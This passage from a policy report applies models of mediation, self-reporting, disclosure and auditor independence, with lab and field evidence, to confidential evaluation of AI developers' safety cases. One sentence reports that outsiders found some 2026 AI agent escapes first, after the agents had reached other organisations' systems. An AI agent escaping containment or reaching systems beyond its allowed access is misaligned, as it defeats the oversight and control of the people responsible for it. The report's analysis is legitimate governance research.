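In the example, the best mediator recommends 0.2 for every model below 0.2. For safer models it usually recommends 0.6, but one time in sixteen, at random, it recommends 0.2. The regulator has no reason to ignore either recommendation, because each equals the average safety of the models that receive it. The few safer models in the bottom group raise that group's average from 0.1 to 0.2. The regulator therefore treats the group less harshly, and developers whose models are near the boundary no longer gain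 by claiming they are above it.

The regulator's average squared error is about 0.083 if it learns nothing, 0.061 with one direct message, 0.053 with the mediator and 0.029 with the best arbitrator. Goltsman and colleagues show that further rounds of direct talk can match the mediator when the gap between what the two sides want is at most 0.125, but that no finite number of rounds can when the gap is between 0.125 and 0.5. Above 0.5, neither a mediator nor an arbitrator can get any useful information out of the developer.

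The arbitrator does better by restraining the regulator. The best arbitration rule lets the developer choose any level of freedom up to 0.8 and requires the regulator to accept that choice. Most developers then reveal exactly how safe their model is, because the regulator cannot use the information to restrict them further. The arbitrator's power to bind the regulator makes developers more candid here without threatening them.

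It would be hard to run a safety evaluation like the best mediator, because the evaluator would have to give some good models a bad opinion at random and could not explain its reasons without revealing which opinions were random. Goltsman and colleagues also find that a mediator that only passes on or filters what it hears is worthless in this setting, because the developer could do that itself. These results therefore give little support for an evaluator that writes honest, reasoned opinions, unless it can also check what the developer tells it.

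In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model disputes in which both sides have secrets. In their model, a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents exactly as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. They had wars between states in mind, but they note that economists also use private information to explain costly trials.

In an invented example, two sides contest a prize worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects to get 65 and the weak side 15. Equally matched sides expect 40 each. The best arbitrator gives a strong side about 61.7 against a weak one. When both sides claim to be strong, the arbitrator lets them fight two times in three, because otherwise every weak side would claim to be strong.

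A mediator cannot make a strong side accept 61.7 if that side knows its opponent is weak, since fighting would bring 65. So it offers 65 seven times in nine and 50 the other two times, which averages 61.7. It also offers 50 to two strong sides whenever it tries to settle their dispute. A strong side that receives an offer of 50 therefore cannot tell what it is facing. It puts the chance of a weak opponent at 40%, and expects

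0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50

from a fight, so it may as well accept. One dispute in six ends in a fight, just as with the arbitrator. If the two sides tell each other their strength directly, the figure is about 21%.

The mediator must meet each side in private and keep what it hears secret. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, say mediators usually do meet the sides privately. The mediator must also be willing to walk away and let some disputes become fights. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediators who cannot commit to this may do no better than direct talks. They add that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation in a model where each side privately knew its cost of fighting, not its chance of winning.

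Experimenters have since tested this kind of mediation in the laboratory, but even if their results matched the model perfectly, applying it to safety cases would be a problem. The mediator's only goal is to prevent fights, and it succeeds by hiding one side's weakness from the other. If the developer's weakness is a false claim about cyberattacks, hiding it might well produce a settlement, but the people at risk from those attacks are not part of the negotiation. An evaluator can also meet each side privately, but it cannot conceal whether a claim the safety case depends on is true in order to reach an agreement.

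### When the facts can be checked

Most of a safety case consists of test results, logs and documents, which the evaluator can at least partly verify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of research, which assumes that speakers can withhold such information but cannot lie about it. This research began with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's example, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

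What an evaluator assumes about silent developers can lead nearly all of them to disclose. Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and every developer has run it. If nobody published a score, the evaluator would assume 3, the average. Developers with a 4 or 5 would then publish to beat that assumption. The average among the silent developers would drop to 2, so those with a 3 would publish too, and then those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, so the evaluator would know their score as well.

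An evaluator can get a developer to disclose results even if it cannot impose fines, as long as the developer cares about its opinion. But the developer must be unable to forge results, disclosure must not burden the developer much, and the evaluator must know that there is a result to disclose. If the developer can plausibly say that a document contains trade secrets or security details, the evaluator has less reason to treat silence as a sign of bad results.

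The evaluator often does not know whether a developer has a result to disclose. Suppose half of developers never ran the test, and the evaluator cannot tell which ones. Developers with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, like those with no result, because the evaluator will estimate that silent developers average about 2.6. Developers with a 3 or more still publish.

The hypothetical developer whose rerun gave worrying results is in this position, because the evaluator has no reason to expect a rerun. The checklist item about reruns changes this. A company with nothing to hide could easily answer it, so refusing would look bad.

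### When reporting earns a lower penalty

A developer might also report a problem to the regulator itself if that brought a smaller fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much smaller it has to be. Someone who has broken a rule faces a sanction s if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Reporting the violation brings a certain, reduced sanction r. A person who cares only about the average outcome will report if

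r ≤ p × s.

If the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent costs a firm 20 on average, so the regulator has to reduce the fine for disclosure to 20 or less. The harder a violation is to detect, the bigger the reduction must be.

If the reduced fine is exactly 20, the average cost of breaking the rule stays the same, so the offer doesn't encourage more violations. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who come forward. A fine below 20 would bring reports too, but it would make breaking the rule cheaper.

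Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people often stay silent even when reporting would reduce their penalty because the reduction may be too small, they may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or they may know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl study offenders who privately learn their own chance of being caught before deciding whether to report. They find that when those chances are evenly spread, the best reduction gets smaller as offenders differ more.

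A frontier developer probably knows better than the regulator how likely a flaw is to come to light. A single discount for self-reporting would therefore tend to attract reports of flaws that were likely to surface anyway. Researchers could check field data for this pattern.

### One developer's calculation

A developer can compare an evaluator with a regulator in the same way. Suppose the developer knows of a flaw that carries a fine of 100, and the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting it. Staying silent would then cost the developer an average of 20 in fines.

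If the developer tells a neutral evaluator about the flaw, it gets help worth 10, which is enough to fix the flaw so that nobody can detect it. The conversation has a 5% chance of leaking and triggering the fine, for an expected cost of 5. Telling the evaluator therefore gains the developer 5 on average, which is 25 better than staying silent. If it tells the regulator instead, it gets the same help but pays the full fine, for a net loss of 90.

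Let F be the fine, h the value of the help, p the chance of detection and q the chance of a leak. The developer tells the evaluator if

h − qF > −pF, which means q < p + h/F.

In this example, the developer stops disclosing once the leak risk exceeds 30%. It discloses to the regulator if the regulator cuts the fine by more than 70%. Without the help, the cut would have to be 80%, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

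Now suppose the help is worth only 3 and a leak costs 100 in lost reputation even without a regulator. Telling the evaluator costs 2 on average, because the 5% risk of a leak carries an expected loss of 5. If no regulator could detect the flaw, silence would cost nothing, so the developer would stay silent. With a 20% chance of detection, silence costs 20 on average, so the developer tells the evaluator. It would still do so if a leak brought both the fine and the loss of reputation, since telling would then cost 7 on average.

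| Situation | Silence | Telling | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, help worth 10, 5% leak risk | −20 | +5 | Tells |
| Regulator, full fine, same help | −20 | −90 | Stays silent |
| Evaluator, help worth 3, no chance of detection | 0 | −2 | Stays silent |
| Evaluator, help worth 3, 20% chance of detection | −20 | −2 | Tells |
| Evaluator, nobody can fix the flaw, no useful help | −20 | −24 | Stays silent |

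An evaluator without powers may therefore depend on a regulator elsewhere to penalize silence, even though the evaluator makes disclosure less risky. When the evaluator's help is worth 3, any chance of detection above 2% is enough to make disclosure the developer's better choice. The evaluator does not need a regulator if its help is worth more than the expected loss from a leak. This is true in the original example, where the developer gains 5 by disclosing whether or not a regulator exists. Whether an evaluator of AI safety cases needs a regulator thus depends partly on how useful its advice is, and a developer with a large safety team of its own may find that advice less useful.

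The last row of the table is less encouraging. Suppose that nobody knows how to fix the flaw and the evaluator has no useful advice. The regulator may still detect it, and a leak is now an additional way to get caught. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24.

The developer loses 24 if it discloses the flaw and 20 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. A developer that calculates this way will tell the evaluator about the flaws it can fix and hide the ones it can't, although the flaws it can't fix may matter more for the safety case.

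The calculation also applies to evaluators with a duty to report, such as the expert bodies Kalkar and colleagues propose. For any flaw that such a body must pass on to the regulator, the chance of a "leak" is 100%. If the regulator then imposed the full fine, telling the body would cost the developer 90, the same as telling the regulator directly. Promising a smaller fine for flaws that reach the regulator this way could restore the developer's incentive to disclose them to the body.

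All these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for AI developers. One is the chance of detection, which is presumably above zero, since Reuters reported that outsiders found some of the 2026 agent escapes first. But those agents had reached other organisations' systems, and an unfavourable test result recorded only inside a company is much harder for outsiders to find.

### Why a developer might not look for faults

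The calculation assumed that the developer already knew about a flaw. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) asked whether a company will look for problems at all. They describe an expensive environmental review at the Coors Brewing Company, which found that beer spilled during brewing was producing harmful and illegal emissions. Coors disclosed the result, and Colorado's health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

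In their model, a company has to investigate before it can fix anything, but investigating makes the regulator more likely to detect what the company finds, partly because investigations leave documents and employees may talk. In an illustrative example, the chance of detection is 30% if the company has investigated and 15% if it has not.

Suppose a problem would cause 60 worth of harm and cost 40 to fix, and the fine is 200. A company that knows about the problem expects to pay 30% of 200, or 60, if it leaves it alone, so it will spend 40 on the repair. But a company that never looks expects to pay only 15% of 200, or 30. Staying ignorant saves it 10 plus the cost of the investigation, and it fails to prevent 60 worth of harm that it could have prevented for 40.

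Enforcement can make a developer more willing to talk about known flaws and less willing to look for new ones. A company that expects a regulator to see the results may tell its engineers not to repeat its safety tests with stronger tools. It can then truthfully confirm on the assurance checklist that nobody has done so. An evaluator can get around this by running the tests itself, if the developer agrees. The developer is more likely to agree if the evaluator's records will not help the regulator build a case. This is an argument for an information barrier between the evaluator and the regulator during testing as well as during discussions with the developer.

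Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine companies more if they haven't investigated. In the example, if the fine for a company that never investigated were 400, not investigating would cost it 60 on average. The company would then do better to investigate and fix the problem, if the investigation cost less than 20.

The regulator usually can't observe whether a company has investigated itself, so the article suggests several indirect signs, including how the regulator found the violation. In its example, internal documents expose 70% of the investigating companies that the regulator catches, but only 20% of the non-investigating companies it catches. The regulator can therefore set a much lower fine when a document revealed the violation. The article gives the two fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but its calculations work only if the lower fine is one and a third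 times the harm.

They also consider an extra fine for any harm that the company would have fixed had it known. An AI developer would then pay a higher penalty for a dangerous capability that a routine test would have uncovered, but no extra penalty for one that nobody could have prevented cheaply. The regulator would need to know roughly what such problems cost to fix, which would be hard in a field this new.

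Disclosure is a less reliable sign of effort. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report its lesser violations to keep the regulator away from the serious ones. A developer could do the same with a neutral evaluator, volunteering a few small flaws early to gain a reputation for frankness. Generous early disclosures are therefore not a good reason for an evaluator to relax its search.

### What the models leave out

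All these models treat the developer as a single actor with one set of interests. Pfaff and Sanchirico chose to treat the company as a unit, and they note that Arlen and Kraakman analysed the same problem as one of employers monitoring employees. In the case of the rerun, employees' interests may differ from the company's. An engineer who reports the rerun may delay a launch and lose a bonus, while the company avoids a fine. Another engineer may badly want outsiders to know about it. The company's interests therefore don't predict what either engineer will do, and a promise that protects the company doesn't protect an employee who fears a manager.

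The models also describe a single encounter, but a frontier developer will need a new safety case for each major model. Repeated dealings could make an evaluator's promise of secrecy more believable, because an evaluator that leaks once may never get another client. They could also make the evaluator reluctant to write a harsh opinion. The developer would have more to lose from being caught in an omission if the same evaluator will review its later models, but it would also have more to lose from admitting something that makes the evaluator suspicious of all of them.

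Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer recognises the flaw and knows the odds. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A developer might similarly believe that an odd test result comes from a bug in the test. It might also misjudge how likely the regulator is to detect the flaw. In the example where help is worth 3, a developer that puts the chance of detection at 1% will stay silent, even if the true chance is 20%.

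## Controlled experiments on mediators, confidentiality and auditors

Two laboratory experiments, run by different research teams, found that people tell a mediator without powers far more than they tell an opponent. But in both experiments, the extra honesty did less good than the models predicted.

### Admitting bad news to a mediator

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) recruited 456 undergraduates in Hong Kong to play 60 rounds of a game with changing partners. In each round, one player (the sender) learned whether the news was good or bad and sent a one-word message to the other (the receiver), who then chose a response. The experiment used neutral letters instead of "good" and "bad". A sender with bad news earned 130 points if the receiver stayed unsure and played safe, but only 10 if the receiver knew the truth and acted on it.

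When players send messages directly, a sender with bad news does best to claim it is good, so receivers should stop believing the messages. In the mediated version, a computer passed on every "bad" message but changed half of the "good" ones to "bad" at random, and everyone knew this rule. A receiver who saw "bad" could not be sure the news was bad, and did best to play safe. If receivers did so, honesty earned a sender with bad news 130 points, while lying earned an average of 105.

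Senders with bad news admitted it through the computer 79% of the time in the first ten rounds and 75% in the last ten. When they communicated directly, the rate fell from 39% to 12%. Companies that have dealt with regulators for years have presumably learned to be less honest with them, as the students did with each other, so the later rounds are probably the better guide to how companies behave.

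The gains in points were modest. In the last ten rounds, senders averaged about 86 points with the computer mediator and 81 without it, and receivers averaged about 90 and 86. Receivers could have averaged 95 by ignoring every message and always playing safe. They fell short partly because, in the mediated game, they answered 23% of "bad" messages with the harsh response, which was a mistake under the computer's rule. Blume and colleagues suggest that roughly a fifth of players reasoned as if there were no mediator.

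These mistakes hurt honest senders. A rough calculation from the published frequencies gives an actual reward for honesty of under 5 points, instead of the 25 the theory predicted. Most senders stayed honest anyway, but an AI developer with more at stake might not. A regulator that reads "not established" as "dangerous" would be making a similar mistake, and developers would soon notice it.

### More honesty, but no more settlements

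In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested Hörner and colleagues' model of disputes, in which a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents as many fights as an arbitrator. They ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of players negotiated over 100 points, and a fight destroyed 30 of them. A strong player won the remaining 70 against a weak one, and equally matched players got 35 each. Players knew only their own strength and could claim to be strong, admit to being weak or say nothing.

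Each group played with direct messages, with a computer mediator that followed the theoretically best rule, and with a fellow student as mediator. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half.

| Who received the message | Weak players who admitted it (1 in 2 strong) | Weak players who admitted it (1 in 3 strong) | Disputes settled (1 in 2 strong) | Disputes settled (1 in 3 strong) |
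|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent | 31% | 30% | 57% | 49% |
| A student mediator | 38% | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| A computer mediator | 57% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Best theoretical result with the computer | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to an opponent, but they did not settle more disputes. Having a student mediator was slightly worse than having none. The students had no training, and anonymity kept them from building a reputation, so a professional might do better.

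The failure had several causes. One was that the computer's best rule depends on players trusting each other's honesty more than they had reason to. When strong players were common, the computer sometimes proposed an even split to hide whom each player was facing. If everyone told the truth, a strong player who received this offer would face another strong player four times in seven, and would expect

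4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50

from a fight, exactly what the offer was worth. But if 43% of weak players claim to be strong, the expected value of a fight rises to about 51. Strong players who had reported their strength truthfully rejected more than a third of these offers. Fighting gained them about one point on average and cost the pair 30.

Concealment cannot fully explain this, because mediation also failed to increase settlements when strong players were rarer, even though the computer's offers then revealed what the opponent had claimed. In those sessions, many weak players still lied, which led the computer to refuse to mediate. Some strong players also pretended to be weak and then rejected the resulting offers. Casella and colleagues point out that these players lost nothing by doing so.

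An evaluator of safety cases should not hide a developer's weakness, so the effect of other people's lies matters more here than the collapse of the hidden offers. A regulator will interpret a favourable opinion according to how candid it thinks developers usually are, and one developer's honesty will do little to change that view.

### What the laboratory results leave open

Both experiments compared talking through a mediator with talking directly to someone whose interests conflicted with the speaker's. Their results therefore support keeping at least part of what a developer says from the regulator. They provide little evidence on whether it matters that the evaluator has no enforcement role, because neither experiment compared a mediator who could punish people with one who could not.

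The computer in New York also had some power, because it could refuse to mediate. When both players claimed to be strong, it refused half the time in some sessions and every time in others. A refusal meant a fight, so a weak player who lied was taking a real risk. Some of the honesty may have come from this threat and some from confidentiality, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A safety evaluator could similarly threaten to withhold an opinion, provided that the developer needs one.

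Students also had only one fact to report, and the experimenters had already asked for it. The experiments therefore do not test whether people volunteer a problem that nobody has asked about, such as the invented developer's worrying rerun. Players could stay silent, but both weak and strong players did so less than 15% of the time. When they faced an opponent directly, more than half of the weak players falsely claimed to be strong. An evaluator who relies on direct questions may be lied to in the same way, although the students ran no risk that someone would check a log.

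### Promises of confidentiality

Survey researchers often ask about drug use, abuse or mental illness. For decades they have studied a simpler version of the problem, which is whether promising confidentiality gets them more answers.

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experiments on whether stronger promises of confidentiality improve response. They found no support for this as a general claim. Promises did help when the questions were sensitive, and this effect was small but remained after they controlled for other variables.

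A promise of confidentiality can also backfire. In some survey experiments, assurances made people less willing to take part, perhaps because a long paragraph about privacy suggested there was something to worry about. An evaluator therefore has reason to keep the promise short and specific. An engineer learns more from "We will not give your test logs to the regulator unless a court orders it" than from two pages of general reassurance. Elaborate secrecy over routine matters, such as the model's version number, might just make people nervous.

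Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of privacy itself in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. They mailed a questionnaire about combat, sexual assault and mental health to 324 male American veterans of the Gulf War era who had applied for disability benefits. A random third received questionnaires with an identifying number. Another third were asked to return theirs in a numbered envelope, which the researchers promptly separated from the answers. The rest were asked to return an unmarked questionnaire and a separate postcard, so nobody could link the answers to a name. The researchers also randomly offered each man $10 or $20.

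The researchers expected each step up in privacy to bring more replies and more disclosure. Response rates were 56%, 63% and 62%, differences that could easily be due to chance. The share of respondents who reported sexual abuse ranged from 14% to 33%, but it was highest among the men with numbered envelopes, who had the middle level of privacy. Offering more money increased replies more than adding privacy did. Of the men offered $20, 68% responded, compared with 53% of those offered $10.

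Only about 60 to 70 men replied in each privacy group, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect like the one Singer and colleagues found. The questionnaires also came with a letter from a medical centre run by the same department that decides on veterans' benefits. Some men may have doubted that the department would keep its promise, and developers might well have similar doubts about an evaluator inside a regulator.

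Murdoch and colleagues also point out that a higher rate of reported abuse in such a trial need not mean that respondents were more honest, because greater privacy may change how many people with something to report take part. A voluntary evaluation scheme would have the same problem. If developers in a confidential scheme disclosed twice as many faults as developers in an open one, the cause might be the confidentiality, or it might be that developers with more faults chose the confidential scheme. A fair comparison would require assigning developers to schemes at random, or planting known faults and counting how many are revealed.

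### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Even complete candor from a developer does little for the public if the evaluator conceals what it learns. The best experimental evidence on this risk comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the plant and the state regulator.

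The scheme's rules included serious safeguards. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

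In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of those plants and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors between about $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

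Back-checks at the other plants showed how inaccurate reporting was under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

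Under the new arrangement, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Much the same auditors reported different results depending on who hired them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work.

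Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average plant in one group was at 191, against a limit of 30, so a plant could cut its waste substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and a few extreme readings at plants under the old arrangement account for part of the estimated drop. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

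The experiment cannot show that independent appointment or payment would work alone, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts need each other, because without back-checks a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Weaker evidence supports two of the parts individually. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, and auditors at plants under the old arrangement became more accurate after a recent back-check.

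### An honest evaluator and a candid developer

The Gujarat experiment tested the auditors' honesty. It barely tested the plants' candour, because auditors could measure chimney emissions without relying on the owners to disclose anything. Plants knew the date of each visit in advance, so they could have run their equipment more cleanly that day without an honest auditor noticing. A developer could mislead an honest evaluator in the same way by preparing its model or staff for the visit.

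A useful opinion therefore needs both parties to be honest. Suppose a developer reveals 60% of the serious problems it knows about, and the evaluator faithfully reports 70% of those. Readers of the opinion then learn about 42% of the problems the developer knows about. A completely honest evaluator would raise this to 60%. It could rise further only if the developer disclosed more or the evaluator found problems itself.

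Efforts to make developers more candid can weaken their incentive to fix problems, and vice versa. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that punished plants, about one in ten of which had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues think that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. Removing the regulator might also have removed the reason to clean up. But developers would probably tell an AI evaluator less if it passed everything on to a regulator.

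A stricter evaluator might also drive clients away. This did not noticeably happen in Gujarat, where about 70% of plants submitted an audit each year under the new arrangement, a similar share to that under the old one. But the law required those audits and a plant that skipped one risked closure, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can decline to be evaluated.

### From students and factories to AI companies

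The people in these experiments had much less at stake than an AI company does. A student who admitted weakness risked a few dollars, while a developer might risk a delayed launch or a lawsuit. It still seems reasonable to expect that developers, too, will say more when their opponent can't easily use it against them. But the students in New York were twice as honest with a computer, and that is not good evidence that a confidential evaluator would have as large an effect on a company's candour.

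The survey results probably apply better to individual engineers than to companies, because an engineer in an interview, like a survey respondent, answers personal questions at some personal risk. To protect an engineer who fears a manager, the evaluator would have to keep the engineer's name from both the developer and the regulator, which is hard when only three people ran the relevant test.

Back-checking looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, since a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. But while two honest laboratories measuring the same smoke can expect similar numbers, two honest AI evaluators may get very different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators to agree with a back-checker could then reward them for copying its methods, including whatever those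 methods miss. It would be safer to pay for complete records and reproducible results, and to treat a disagreement as a reason for more tests.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. If there were only three or four candidates, a developer would soon know them all and could still gain by hosting each one generously. A central fund might help more, because it would at least stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income after a harsh opinion. Whoever ran the fund would need to be independent of the regulator too, or developers might see the evaluator as the regulator's agent.

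A more direct test of candour would use engineers and a realistic safety case with several planted faults. The experimenters would randomly assign engineers to be told either that the evaluator can order changes or that it can only advise. They would also tell half of each group that a regulator will see the evaluator's notes, and the other half that it will not. Each engineer would first give an open account of the system and then answer a checklist, so the experimenters could count volunteered faults separately from those admitted only when asked. Engineers who knew they were in an experiment might still be more honest than a company facing a real launch, but the comparison would separate the effect of the evaluator's powers from the effect of withholding its notes from the regulator.

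## Early neutral evaluation in the courts

For more than thirty years, the federal trial court for Northern California has asked experienced lawyers to give non-binding opinions on real lawsuits. The parties have much more at stake than students in an experiment, and the court's rules specify who may learn what from the session. The procedure is therefore a useful model for evaluating safety cases, although the main studies of it did not measure whether it makes anyone more candid.

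### From referral to opinion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ADR Local Rules*, in force since May 2018, cover alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means resolving a lawsuit without a trial. Most civil cases start in a programme that normally requires the parties to try one of three non-binding processes: early neutral evaluation, mediation, or a settlement conference with a magistrate judge. A case goes to evaluation only if the assigned judge orders it. The judge may do so if all the parties agree, at one party's request, or on the judge's own initiative, so a party can be sent to evaluation against its will.

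Court staff then appoint an evaluator from a panel of lawyers. Evaluators need at least 15 years in practice, experience of federal lawsuits and expertise in the subject of the case. The parties can object to an evaluator within seven days, but neither side can choose one alone. The evaluator works unpaid for up to two hours of preparation and the first four hours of the session, and can charge after that only if everyone agrees to continue. The parties may not give the evaluator gifts. These rules largely avoid the problem in Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

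The session normally takes place within 90 days of the judge's order. At least a week beforehand, each party sends the evaluator and the other parties a written statement covering the main issues, the key evidence and the information it still needs before it can negotiate. The parties must usually attend in person, along with the lawyers who would handle the trial, and a company must send someone with authority to settle. Nobody cross-examines witnesses or records the discussion. Each side presents its case. The evaluator then assesses the strengths and weaknesses of both cases, explains the reasoning and, where feasible, estimates the defendant's chance of losing and the likely damages.

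The evaluator must write the opinion before talking privately with either side. The parties can negotiate before hearing it if they all agree, but any one of them can insist on hearing it. They can then settle, arrange to share more information or continue the lawsuit. The evaluator can order some follow-up, such as a reply to a settlement offer, but cannot decide what the issues are, impose sanctions or make anyone hand over evidence. The evaluator reports to the court only the date of the session, any follow-up and whether the case settled.

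Writing the opinion before settlement talks begin is a good precaution, because an evaluator who was already helping the parties to bargain might slant it to get a deal. The ban on private talks before then means that a party that admits a weakness to the court evaluator also admits it to its opponent. In the mediation that economists have modelled, by contrast, the mediator meets each side alone and hides what each says from the other.

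### Rule 5-12 and its exceptions

ADR Local Rule 5-12 therefore protects the parties from other people, above all from the judge. It covers the written statements, everything that anyone says at the session, every position taken and every view expressed on the merits. Nobody may disclose this information to the assigned judge or to people outside the lawsuit, or use it for any purpose in a current or future proceeding in that court. The rule does not prohibit disclosure if:

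- all the parties and the evaluator agree to it;
- it concerns only the terms of a signed settlement;
- it takes place in a later confidential ADR or settlement proceeding under the court's rules;
- someone is reporting a possible breach of the rules to the magistrate judge who oversees the programme, or answering that judge's questions about one;
- the evaluator is talking to the programme's staff, who must keep the information confidential;
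- a participant or the evaluator is answering questions from people whom the court has authorised to study the programme; or
- the law otherwise requires it.

The parties can take a complaint to the overseeing magistrate judge, who hears it under seal, keeps it from the assigned judge and can impose sanctions. These protections don't extend to private evaluators, even when the parties hire one with the assigned judge's approval. An AI developer that hires an evaluator by contract would likewise need another source of legal protection for the records.

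A scheme for AI safety cases should probably have a similar exception for authorised researchers. Without it, nobody outside the scheme could find out whether confidentiality was working.

### The 2007 opinion

After an evaluation, one case went to a settlement judge, who helps the parties negotiate but cannot decide the case. The defence lawyer told this judge that the evaluator thought the defendant "significantly more likely than not" to win on every claim, and attached the evaluator's seven-page opinion. The plaintiff complained that this broke Rule 5-12. Magistrate Judge Brazil (2007), in *In re Prohibition Against Disclosing ENE Communications to Settlement Judges*, ruled that the disclosure was forbidden without the consent of all the parties and the evaluator.

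Brazil reasoned that an evaluation helps the parties only if they are frank about their evidence and about which of their claims are weak. They will be frank only if they have a "sense of safety", meaning confidence that what they say will not hurt them later. They need this most when the evaluation comes early, before they have secured their evidence and before the court has ruled on the main legal questions.

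An early opinion is also more likely to be wrong, because it rests on limited evidence. In this lawsuit, the plaintiff changed the complaint well after the evaluation, a change the evaluator might not have foreseen. According to Brazil, a well-advised party therefore considers how likely the opinion is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong opinion could do. The harm grows with the number of people who might learn of the opinion.

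The defence lawyer had shown the opinion only to a settlement judge, who had no formal power over the case, but Brazil thought the parties might still reasonably fear such a judge's influence. A settlement judge might press a party for concessions and use its earlier admissions as leverage. Settlement judges are also generalists with limited time, whereas the evaluator was a specialist who had spent almost a whole day on the session. The written opinion used the phrase "this evaluator finds" at least three times, which made it look like a ruling. Brazil noted the irony that a more careful opinion is riskier to disclose, because a judge will give it more weight.

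Brazil also thought that the court had to take groundless fears into account. Some lawyers suspected that a magistrate judge would privately tell a district judge, if asked, what had happened in settlement talks. He believed they were mistaken, but their suspicion would still make them guarded in those talks.

Brazil expected disclosure to settlement judges to make some parties resist evaluation, and others more tactical and less forthcoming when they attended. Brazil also expected the settlement judge's own view to lose value, because a party that had received an unfavorable evaluation would suspect the judge of repeating it.

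The defence lawyer had some good arguments. One was that the rules already barred settlement judges from passing confidential information to the assigned judge. Brazil replied that this bar had an exception for "case-specific" orders, and nobody could predict when a judge might issue one. The lawyer also pointed out that the settlement judge had ordered each party to assess its chances candidly and explain its position, which was difficult without mentioning the evaluator. Brazil answered that a party could use all the evaluator's reasoning without revealing whose it was.

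Finally, the lawyer argued that a public body might have to explain to voters why it had settled or refused to. Brazil replied that the body's decision-makers count as a party and may hear the evaluation, and that giving it to the public would defeat the purpose of confidentiality. He accepted that his ruling had a drawback, since a defendant that lowers its offer after a favourable evaluation, for example, cannot fully explain why. But he considered this much less serious than the harm disclosure would do to evaluations.

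These are sensible predictions from someone who knew the programme well and had helped to train its evaluators, but they are not measurements. The opinion's only direct evidence of how parties behave comes from the plaintiff's lawyer, who said he would never have requested an evaluation if he had known that a settlement judge might see the result. He said this while complaining about the disclosure of an opinion that had gone against his client, and his statement concerns whether he would have taken part, not how much he would have disclosed.

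The court has since relaxed the rule. The 2012 version, reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Overview of the ADR Multi-Option Program*, let the parties disclose an evaluation in a later confidential settlement proceeding if they agreed to, without the evaluator's consent. The current exception for such proceedings does not mention consent. On a plain reading, the defence lawyer could now do what Brazil forbade, although a commentary elsewhere in the rules suggests parties may still need agreement before they describe earlier negotiations to a mediator.

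The current rules also partly address Brazil's concern. A case-specific order that lets information from a settlement conference reach the assigned judge must now be issued before the conference, so the parties at least know in advance. Researchers could compare evaluations before and after these changes to see whether parties became more guarded, but the studies described below are all too old for this comparison.

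### What researchers measured

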